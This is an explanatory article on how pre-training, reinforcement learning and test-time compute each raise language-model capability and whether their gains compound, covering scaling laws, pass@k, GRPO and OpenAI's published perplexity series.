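# How pre-training, reinforcement learning and test-time compute combine to raise AI capability

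## What the three layers are and what it means for gains to compound

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Its ability on a given task depends on three layers of computation. Developers first pre-train the network to predict text. They then train it further, increasingly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. After training, users spend computation on the task itself by letting the model write out long reasoning, try several times or run programs. Each layer costs money and improves results. It is harder to tell whether the gains simply add up or whether each layer makes the others more valuable. The answer affects how fast one should expect AI to improve.

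### The path of one model

Most leading companies keep their training recipes private. The Allen Institute for AI published the whole recipe of its Olmo 3 family, so the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think makes a convenient example. (Parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers that training sets.)

Pre-training means training a model to predict the next token on a very large body of text and code. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one. At every position the network assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusts the weights so that the token that actually follows becomes more probable. The usual measure of success is the pre-training loss, or log-perplexity, where lower is better. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token in text kept out of training. With natural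 logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a tenth would have a loss of 2.30. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that its 32-billion-parameter model went through 5.5 trillion tokens, which took about 9.5 days on 512 processors and another 35 days on 1,024.

Mid-training keeps the prediction objective but narrows the data towards the target tasks. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and *OctoThinker* (2025) says it reportedly came from an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens per run, rich in mathematics, code and question answering, with some instructions and worked reasoning mixed in. The stage took a day and a half and raised the model's average score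 on several mathematics tests from 48.4 to 69.7. The average then fell to 61.4 after a further stage of training on long documents, which extended the amount of text the model can handle at once to about 65,000 tokens. The model that results from these stages, before post-training, is called the base model.

Post-training covers everything after that. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three methods, all of which were used to train Olmo 3 Think. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token prediction on example answers. Olmo 3 Think was trained on about 2.25 million of these, many with reasoning written by other models. Preference tuning uses pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces attempts, a checker or another model scores each one, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more likely.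 OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki describes the whole sequence as building a predictor and then drawing out its latent capabilities.

Ettinger and colleagues report scores after each step. The last column comes from a later run that continued the RL for another 21 days.

| Test | SFT | Preference tuning | RL | Longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
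| OMEGA (mathematics) | 43.1 | 45.2 | 50.6 | 53.4 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |

Performance in mathematics improves at every step, while factual recall ends lower than it began. The table covers only one sequence of steps, so it cannot show how much the same RL would have added to a weaker base model.

Olmo's budget is also not typical of the largest companies. Its extra 21 days of RL used about 12% as many processor-days as pre-training. Lambert reproduces estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that show pre-training at Anthropic and OpenAI combined falling from 67% of all computation in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training and RL rise from 5% to 55%. These estimates come from outside the companies, and the figures for later quarters are projections.

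### Using the model

Test-time compute, or inference compute, is the computation a trained model uses on a task while its weights stay fixed. Much of it goes into reasoning tokens. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) defines a reasoning model as one that outputs an intermediate trace working through the question before it answers. Users can often choose how long that trace runs. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, from July 2026, have roughly five or six effort settings each.

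Evaluators can vary more than the number of tokens. Elicitation effort here means everything used to bring out a model's performance while its weights stay fixed: tokens, attempts, tools, feedback, prompts and scaffold. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its context and controls when it can continue. Every score depends on these choices. For example, Ettinger and colleagues capped each answer at 32,768 tokens, and say that some rival models would probably do better with a larger allowance.

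Repeated attempts need a measure of their own. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a task is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, the chance that 128 attempts all fail is 0.98^128, or about 7.5%, so at least one succeeds about 92% of the time.

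That figure is for a single problem, and the average over a benchmark's many problems can behave quite differently. Suppose a model has a 4% chance of solving each of half the problems on any attempt and never solves the other half. Its average success rate is still 2%, but its pass@128 is only about 50%, because more attempts don't help with the half it never solves. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) show that, more generally, the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with attempts, but a tail of very hard problems can make the benchmark average improve much more slowly.

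In practice, researchers estimate pass@k from a finite sample. The standard method, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), is to generate n ≥ k attempts, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n include a correct one. Putting the observed success rate into the first formula instead gives estimates that are too low on average. Both formulas assume that attempts are independent, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses because some evaluations ignore it. Letting an attempt build on feedback from the last one is a different procedure and should have its own name.

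Pass@k also assumes that something can recognise a correct attempt. In the 2% example, 128 attempts contain two or three correct answers on average, and a proof checker or a good set of software tests can pick one out. Without such a check, an attempt picked at random is still right only 2% of the time, and a majority vote helps only if the wrong answers vary so much that two or three matching correct answers are the most common.

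OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the company's first reasoning model, o1, reports results that show this gap. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. A version trained further for programming also entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it could submit 50 solutions per problem. It scored 213 points with OpenAI's selection method, and would have scored 156 if the submissions had been picked at random from its candidates. When allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362 without any selection method, which is above the gold-medal threshold and shows that the model was producing good solutions that the selection method failed to find.

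### Stacking, compounding and substitution

The same announcement contained the chart that is the source of the public claim about combining layers. Lambert and Raschka both still use it in 2026. Its two panels plot o1's single-attempt accuracy on AIME against compute, and accuracy rises with training compute in one panel and with test-time compute in the other. Both compute axes are logarithmic, so each equal step along them multiplies compute by the same factor.

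The chart's training axis almost certainly shows RL compute alone, which means the chart does not vary pre-training. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* points out that if the axis included pre-training, OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with badly incomplete pre-training. OpenAI's own text also equates train-time compute with reinforcement learning. The chart therefore doesn't support the reading in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, which took the training panel to represent pre-training and concluded that thinking time could substitute for it surprisingly well.

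Layers *stack* if each raises performance when the others are held fixed. They *compound* if improving one layer increases the gain from another. One layer *substitutes* for another if more of it can make up for less of the other, as when a small model given many attempts matches a large model given one.

The o1 chart is good evidence that RL and test-time compute stack. It does not show that they compound, because neither panel shows how the gain from one changes with the amount of the other. Layers that stack can usually be traded to some degree, so a finding of substitution adds little, and it is not evidence against compounding. For example, extra width can make up for missing height in a rectangle's area, yet each extra metre of width adds more area to a taller rectangle.

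If the layers only stack, a developer can measure what RL adds to today's base model and expect about the same gain on the next one, but if they compound, that estimate will be too low.

### Why the verdict depends on the scale

Testing whether gains compound requires at least four scores, from a weak and a strong model each run at low and high effort. The following example is invented.

| | Little effort | Much effort | Gain in points | Success rate multiplied by | Odds multiplied by |
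|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10% | 20% | 10 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| Strong model | 30% | 50% | 20 | 1.67 | 2.33 |

Measured in percentage points, the strong model gains twice as much from effort as the weak model, so the layers compound. Measured as a ratio, the weak model gains more. Measured in odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), the two gain almost equally, which leaves almost no difference to explain.

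Medical statisticians face the same problem in trials that test two treatments at once. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) defines the interaction between treatments separately on each of these three scales and notes that if there is no interaction on one scale, there must be one on another. Percentage points suit readers who care how many problems get solved. Odds are fairer for comparing models with different scores, since a model at 95% has only five points left to gain. A claim that gains compound should name its scale, and it deserves more confidence if it holds on several.

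Gains measured in percentage points can compound through arithmetic alone. If one model solves a problem 1% of the time and another solves it 2% of the time, ten independent attempts with a perfect checker raise the first model's success rate by about 9 points and the second's by about 16. With 500 attempts, the same two models both get close to 100%, and the weaker one gains slightly more.

The test is also noisy, because it compares two differences and so combines the errors in all four scores. With 200 questions per cell and independent scores, the ten-point interaction in the table would have a standard error of about six points, too large to rule out chance. Using the same questions in every cell usually reduces this error.

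To show that better pre-training caused a stronger model's larger gain, researchers have to vary the pre-training and hold the rest fixed. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* (Bulbulia, 2024) separates the joint effect of two deliberate interventions from a case where one intervention works differently in different groups. Two off-the-shelf models are groups in this sense. They may differ in size, data and post-training all at once, so comparing their gains doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training.

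### Measuring gains in training compute

Another scale measures an improvement by the increase in training compute that would raise performance by the same amount. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) call this the compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They take a model trained with compute C, add an improvement such as a tool or a better prompt, and estimate C′, the training compute a model without the improvement would need to reach the same score. The gain is C′/C, so an improvement equivalent to five times the training compute has a gain of 5.

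Davidson and colleagues surveyed published results and found gains above 5 for most techniques and above 20 for some. Prompting a model to work step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks, but took about ten times as much compute to run. These figures are rough, often lower bounds, and each applies to 2023 models on particular benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues also warned that such gains might compound with scale, since step-by-step prompting typically helped bigger models more, but they did not try to measure the effect.

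On this scale, compounding means that the multiplier itself grows with training compute. Suppose a score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute. A technique that adds a flat 10 points is then worth 10 times the compute at any scale. A technique that steepens the rise to 12 points per tenfold increase is worth 2.5 times the compute after two such increases and 10 times after five. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also distinguishes progress that shifts the curve from progress that changes its slope, but leaves the size of the slope change to future work. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) replaces the single multiplier with a function of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the fixed multiplier misspecified, because algorithmic progress so far has mostly favoured large scales. It adds that developers may have found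 such algorithms because they kept scaling up. This evidence concerns model training in general and does not settle whether RL or test-time compute behaves the same way.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the measure to o1 and found its gain equivalent to using about nine times the training compute of GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on a test of PhD-level science questions. Across several models and tests, the central estimate was around 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100. Epoch AI also tried to separate the effects of reasoning training and extra thinking, using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which runs with or without extended thinking. If this model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training, as Epoch AI assumed, the two contributed about equally. But nobody tested the older model with the same long thinking budget, so we can't tell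 whether the extra thinking would have helped as much without the training.

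## What pre-training contributes and how it is measured

Pre-training has the most predictable returns of the three layers. The loss on held-out text falls smoothly as models and datasets grow, and researchers can forecast it from small runs. Nobody has found an equally good way to forecast what a model with a given loss will be able to do.

In symbols, the loss on a text of T tokens is

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

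where p is the model's probability for token xₜ given the tokens before it. The formula doesn't mention mathematics or programming. But the training text includes worked sums, proofs and programs, and a model that can follow the reasoning in them will predict them better than one that has only learned which words tend to appear together. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes the division of labour this way: pre-training gives a model knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the harness lets the model apply it.

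Prediction is also equivalent to compression. With a standard coding method, a computer can store a token in about log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so better predictions make a smaller file. That is why Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, uses "compressor" and "predictor" interchangeably for a pre-trained model.

### The scaling law

The best-known formula for the loss comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) they fitted the results with

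L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that researchers estimate from the runs.

- E is the floor, the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text. It is above zero because earlier text never fully determines what comes next. No amount of training tells a model which name a stranger will give.
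- A/N^α is the penalty for limited size. It shrinks as the model grows, and α sets how fast.
- B/D^β is the penalty for limited training text, and it shrinks in the same way as D grows.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its size penalty is 0.052 and its data penalty is 0.251, which gives a loss of 1.993. The team then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its penalties are 0.083 and 0.163, which gives a loss of 1.936. The two runs used about the same amount of compute, because training takes roughly 6 × N × D basic arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOPs). Gopher was too big for the amount of text it was trained on, and Chinchilla beat it on a wide range of tests.

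The formula also shows how quickly returns diminish. If a developer splits compute C optimally between model size and data, the part of the loss above the floor falls in proportion to C^−0.15, where 0.15 is αβ/(α + β). Halving that part takes about 90 times as much compute. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later refitted the data, and its constants lower the figure to about 50.

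The philosopher Toby Ord gives a much higher figure in the interview *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*. He says that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much compute, which he calls "quite bad scaling". *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports an exponent of 0.05, which gives this number, since 2^20 is about a million. The paper's formula has no floor, so halving the loss means halving all of it, including any part that no model could remove. When that part makes up two-thirds of the loss, an exponent of 0.15 on the rest looks like an exponent of 0.05 on the whole. Much of the gap between a factor of 90 and a factor of a million therefore comes from whether the formula counts the irremovable part as error.

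Developers no longer use the 2022 paper's ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Olmo 3 used about 170, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run afterwards. The constants in the paper's equation don't carry over to current models either, since they depend on the architecture, the tokenizer and the training data. But developers still fit equations of the same form to small training runs before paying for large ones.

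### OpenAI's loss series

Large companies rarely publish their language models' losses, but OpenAI did so in November 2026, in a post by Pachocki titled *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Its chart covers the company's base models from GPT-3.5 onwards, all predicting the same text. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes this text as a fixed, held-out snapshot of company code. Pachocki's purpose was partly political, as he wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none would cross until methods for understanding and monitoring models reach a set milestone.

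The numbers depend on the base of the logarithm. Raschka says the chart uses natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits, the unit for base-2 logarithms. This is his description, not OpenAI's, but it matches the usual convention in machine learning. Undoing the logarithm gives the typical probability the model assigns to the correct token, which for GPT-3.5 is e^−0.99, or 37%.

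| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | 45% or more | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Model given open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | "Groundbreaking" results |
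| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

These probabilities are geometric means, so low values pull them down more than they would an ordinary average. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 90% in one place and 10% in another, the ordinary average is 50% but the geometric mean is 30%. If OpenAI's figures turn out to be in bits, the probability would be 50% for GPT-3.5 and 59% for the model at 0.76.

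An increase from 40% to 47% per token compounds over the length of a text. The difference between 0.91 and 0.76 is 0.15 nats per token, which adds up to 15 nats over 100 tokens, or perhaps ten lines of code. The better model therefore gives the actual text a probability about three million times as high.

Progress between these points was uneven. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was an exception, scoring about as well as GPT-5.5 did over a year later. The loss has been falling again since GPT-5.3. GPT-6.2 is far ahead of GPT-5.2, and an internal model is even further ahead. Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI automating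 the work.

Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, soon reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base, in a statement that thezvi reproduces. He put this in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies' numbers are directly comparable because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test text.

### Pachocki's argument for watching the loss

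Pachocki sees prompting, fine-tuning and RL all as ways to elicit abilities latent in the pre-trained predictor. He holds that surprising new abilities mainly come from better prediction, so the loss is the main number to track. He also expects the loss to remain useful longer than benchmarks. Running GPT-2 on most modern tests would make little sense, and GPT-4 had largely saturated the tests used in GPT-2's time.

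Elicitation effort, as defined earlier, leaves the weights fixed, but he also uses "elicit" for RL, which changes them. Calling RL elicitation implies that the base model already had the abilities, and researchers disagree about how far that is true.

Pachocki's best example is reasoning. He says GPT-4 could already use step-by-step working productively, which motivated OpenAI to train for it directly and led to modern reasoning models. He stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. thezvi reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, made the same point in response to the chart.

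A developer may be able to use a scaling law to predict that the next model will reach a loss of 0.70, but not to predict what that model will do. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but says he doesn't know what they will be, which makes his forecast hard to disprove.

His evidence from mathematics is more concrete. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results began once it switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. thezvi accepts this account but doubts that it shows the lower loss caused the jump, because everything about these models improves over time. That objection seems right, since the newer model may well have had better RL too. To separate the two causes, OpenAI would have to apply the same RL to base models with different losses. Joint laws that link pre-training loss to RL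 reward are a step toward separating them.

### Objections to the series

The loss leaves out everything that happens after pre-training. Pachocki concedes this, noting that chain-of-thought reasoning increases capability drastically without lowering the loss. OpenAI's reasoning models all arrived after GPT-4, yet the loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. thezvi concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Pachocki could answer that this progress drew on abilities GPT-4 already had. But a loss near 0.91 would then describe both the original GPT-4 and a far more capable model, so it can't measure capability without some account of what post-training and reasoning add.

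Toby Ord has raised a different worry, that the shape of the chart is an artefact of measurement. Thezvi doubts this but thinks it possible, and reports that OpenAI admits the held-out set is small. A small set makes the scores noisier, but the effect is reduced here because every model predicts the same text, and a hard passage is hard for all of them. A bias that changed from one model to the next would distort the chart more.

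The tokenizer is one possible source. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has about twice the vocabulary, so it tends to cut a text into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If it produced 5% fewer tokens on this code, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the chart understates progress after GPT-4, and the flat stretch is partly due to the switch. The switch can't explain the steep fall in 2026, which came much later.

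Because the test text is code, a developer can lower this loss by putting more code into the training mix, without making the model better at predicting anything else. Pachocki acknowledges that code predictions from the older models GPT-2 and GPT-3 are a poor guide to their general abilities, given what they trained on. He chose the internal codebase because OpenAI relies most on the loss on that code to judge its own progress. He also thinks scores on general text would still be informative. Publishing them would be a simple way to test Ord's suspicion.

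Another difficulty is that nobody knows the loss floor for this text, the E in the scaling law. Pachocki notes that as models approach it, smaller drops in loss will correspond to larger leaps in ability. The uncertainty already affects how to interpret the existing data points. If the floor is 0.50, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removes 37% of the loss above it, which under the 2022 law's exponent is equivalent to using about 20 times the compute. If the floor is 0.65, the same fall removes 58% and is equivalent to using nearly 300 times the compute. The exponent may not suit OpenAI's data, but the gap between these estimates suggests that the raw difference of 0.15 is hard to interpret without knowing the floor.

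Researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. This is true of any measure of prediction, because people's writing contains mistakes and a good predictor of that writing has to predict them too.

### Bits per byte and Magic's efficiency claim

Most companies can't do what Microsoft did, because they have their own tokenizers and no access to OpenAI's code. For comparisons between them, Suleyman suggests bits per byte, which divides the information needed to encode a text by the text's length in bytes:

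bits per byte = loss in nats / (ln 2 × average bytes per token).

A loss of 0.80 nats per token on text with four bytes per token comes to 0.29 bits per byte. Since a byte holds eight bits, a compressor built on that model would shrink the text to under 4% of its size, not counting the model itself. Bits per byte can be compared across models with different tokenizers, but companies would still have to agree on a test text, and differences in training data would still affect the scores.

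In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026), Magic, a company that develops coding agents, used bits per byte to support its claim that its pre-training recipe is more than ten times as compute-efficient as those of the leading open-weight base models, whose weights anyone can download. Magic trained models with roughly 10^21 to 10^24 FLOPs, fitted a scaling law to their losses, and worked out how much compute its recipe would need to match each rival. Dividing the rival's compute by that amount gives a compute-equivalent gain, the measure Davidson and colleagues used, applied here to loss. The table shows the results in bits per byte, with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the rival.

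| Held-out text | Magic, 10^21 | Magic, 10^22 | Magic, 10^23 | Magic, 10^24 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.246 | 0.222 | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.202 | 48× |
| Research papers | 0.527 | 0.463 | 0.407 | 0.383 | 0.404 | 45× |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.890 | 0.770 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 0.678 | 127× |

Magic puts the cost of matching DeepSeek V4 Pro at about $0.5 million and the cost of a run ten times larger at about $4 million. It estimates that reaching the larger run's loss with DeepSeek's recipe would cost over $100 million. Magic attributes the savings to tens of changes in architecture, optimizer, training objective and data. It also reports that many ideas that improved tiny models did not improve big ones. Returns still diminish under the new recipe. If the four runs are evenly spaced, the last tenfold increase in compute produced less than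 half the improvement of the one before it on all three kinds of text.

Magic produced these figures about its own product. It built the test sets and removed documents that overlapped with its training data. An outside firm, Fireworks, checked the rival models' scores, but Magic's own scores are unverified. The size of the advantage also depends heavily on the text. The code set includes Magic's own codebase. Another company's model, Kimi K3, wrote the mathematical solutions, so that set partly tests how well each model predicts Kimi's style. Magic's claimed gain on that set ranges from 15 times over Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra to 127 times over DeepSeek V4 Pro. Magic also gave low priority to subjects such as local news and facts about notable people, so gains on code and mathematics are weak evidence of gains on those subjects.

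The rival models may not represent the best current recipes either. Magic could not test the base models behind Claude, Gemini or GPT, because their developers don't release them. It cites results in which Meta's Muse Spark was 3.3 times as efficient as the older Kimi K2. If that ratio held on code, Magic's lead over Muse Spark would be about ninefold, compared with the 31-fold lead it claims over Kimi K2.

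Even a ninefold gain would make training compute a poor guide to the quality of a base model, since two developers using the same compute could reach very different losses. thezvi reports a similar point about OpenAI's proposal from Tenobrus, who works at the evaluation organisation METR but was speaking personally. Tenobrus is unsure that perplexity is exactly the right basis for limits on development but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of how AI speeds up its own research.

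## How reinforcement learning works and how its returns scale

In pre-training, the model learns from a known next token at every position in the text, whereas in reinforcement learning (RL) it may write thousands of tokens before getting a single score. For mathematics and programming, a program can produce that score by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the code against tests. Researchers call this RL with verifiable rewards, and most published work on how RL scales uses it.

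### One update, step by step

The usual starting point is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) sets out its formulas and builds a new recipe on a modified version. One update has four steps.

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem. Sampling is random, so the answers differ.
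2. A checker gives each answer a reward, here 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's *advantage*, which measures how well it did compared with the model's other attempts.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens in answers with a negative advantage become less probable.

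Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, so a rare success gets more weight.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a wrong answer contains nine good steps and one arithmetic slip, the update makes all ten less likely. This is crude, but good steps appear more often in correct answers, so these errors in credit tend to average out over many problems.

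GRPO also limits how far one batch of answers can move any token. For each token it computes the ratio ρ, the token's probability now divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The token's contribution to the objective is

min(ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage),

where the clip function holds ρ between the two limits. Take ε = 0.2, the value Khatri and colleagues used when they reproduced DeepSeek's recipe, and a token that had a probability of 30%. If it belongs to a correct answer, the objective favours raising it only as far as 36%. If it belongs to a wrong answer, the objective favours lowering it only as far as 24%. Beyond those points the token drops out of the update. The limit matters because the algorithm often makes several updates from one batch, and by the last of them the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers.

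The clip restricts rare tokens the most, since a token with a 1% probability can only rise to 1.2%. DAPO, a popular variant, raises the upper limit, to 0.28 in its original form, so that rare tokens can gain probability faster and the model's answers stay varied.

### Groups with nothing to learn from

If all eight answers are right, the mean reward is 1 and every advantage is zero. If all eight are wrong, the mean is 0 and every advantage is again zero. Either way the group contributes nothing to the update, although the model spent just as much compute writing it. (Some recipes add further terms to the objective, such as a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and those still apply.)

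If each answer independently has probability p of being correct, a group of G answers is all correct or all incorrect with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G.

| Chance that one answer is right | Wasted groups of 8 | Wasted groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | almost none |

The table is symmetrical, so a problem the model solves 99% of the time wastes as many groups as one it solves 1% of the time. In this kind of RL, the model learns from problems it solves only some of the time, and the supply of such problems changes as the model improves. Khatri and colleagues exclude the uniform groups from each batch's average and permanently remove any problem that the model has solved at least 90% of the time.

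Generating the answers takes most of the compute. In the study's standard setup, each update used 48 problems with 16 answers each, and each answer could be up to about 14,000 tokens long. Of the 80 processors in a run, 64 generated answers and the other 16 updated the weights.

### ScaleRL and the S-shaped curve

Khatri and colleagues wanted for RL what developers already had for pre-training, a way to forecast a large run from a small one. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour) on a dense model with 8 billion parameters and on Llama 4 Scout, a 17B×16 mixture-of-experts model. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. Their measure was the pass rate on 1,000 mathematics problems that they held out of a training set of about 53,000. They modelled it as

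R_C − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and R_C is the pass rate after RL compute C. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

With B = 1, the model has made half its gain at C_mid, 80% at 4 × C_mid and 94% at 16 × C_mid. The second fourfold increase takes four times as much additional compute as the first and adds less than half as much gain. With a larger B, the gain happens over a narrower range of compute. For the team's standard 8-billion-parameter recipe, B was 1.92, so the model had made 7% of its gain at a quarter of C_mid and 93% at four times C_mid.

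The team called its final recipe ScaleRL and ran it on the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, about 52 days on 80 GPUs. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out an erratic early stretch, and it closely matched the pass rates in the second half of the run. For Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours continued to match the results up to 45,000.

This test is less demanding than the doubling of compute suggests. With the constants fitted to the large run, the formula puts the model at 93% of its total gain after 50,000 hours and 98% after 100,000. The second half of the run could therefore add at most about three percentage points, whatever the starting pass rate. Khatri and colleagues allow an error of two points in the ceiling, based on three repeats of a smaller run.

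The estimated ceiling still depended on the choice of curve. A power law fitted to the same 50,000 hours put the ceiling at a pass rate of 100%, although the run was levelling off near 65%. Leaving out more of the early data lowered the power law's estimate to 74%, while the S-curve's estimate stayed at 64.5%.

Close to the ceiling, the formula behaves like the pre-training law, with the remaining gap shrinking as a power of compute. With the large run's B of 1.70, halving that gap takes about 1.5 times the compute, whereas halving the pre-training loss above its floor took about 90 times. This doesn't make RL the better use of compute, because the ceiling applies to one recipe, one model and one set of problems, and a run that approaches it so quickly soon has little left to gain.

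### What moves the ceiling

The team tested design choices one at a time on the 8-billion-parameter model, mostly in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. Two changes raised the fitted ceiling by a lot.

One was numerical precision. The processors that generate answers and those that update the weights run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. This mismatch distorts the ratio ρ, which should equal 1 when the weights haven't changed. Using 32-bit arithmetic in the output layer, where the mismatch is worst, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

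The other was the loss type, the exact form of the objective. Under GRPO and DAPO, a token that passes the clip limit stops contributing. CISPO caps the token's weight instead, so the model keeps learning from it. CISPO and another alternative, GSPO, reached clearly higher ceilings than DAPO. Even changing DAPO's upper clip limit changed its ceiling.

By contrast, the methods for averaging the loss over tokens and rescaling advantages, and the use of a penalty for long answers, mainly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues are less consistent about letting the generators switch to new weights mid-answer. In their main text, they describe this as a gain in speed with at most a slight effect on the ceiling, but in an appendix they count it among the few choices that shift the ceiling.

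The ceilings in these tests are also estimates from short runs. When the team instead started from the finished recipe and undid one choice at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, every version reached a ceiling within the two-point error margin. Going back to DAPO's loss or to lower precision mostly slowed training. This is probably because several of the fixes prevent the same kinds of instability, so the recipe can stay stable without one of them. On Scout, though, 32-bit precision still helped in the full recipe.

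Enlarging the run raised the ceiling more dependably.

| ScaleRL run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Batch size 2,048 instead of 768 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

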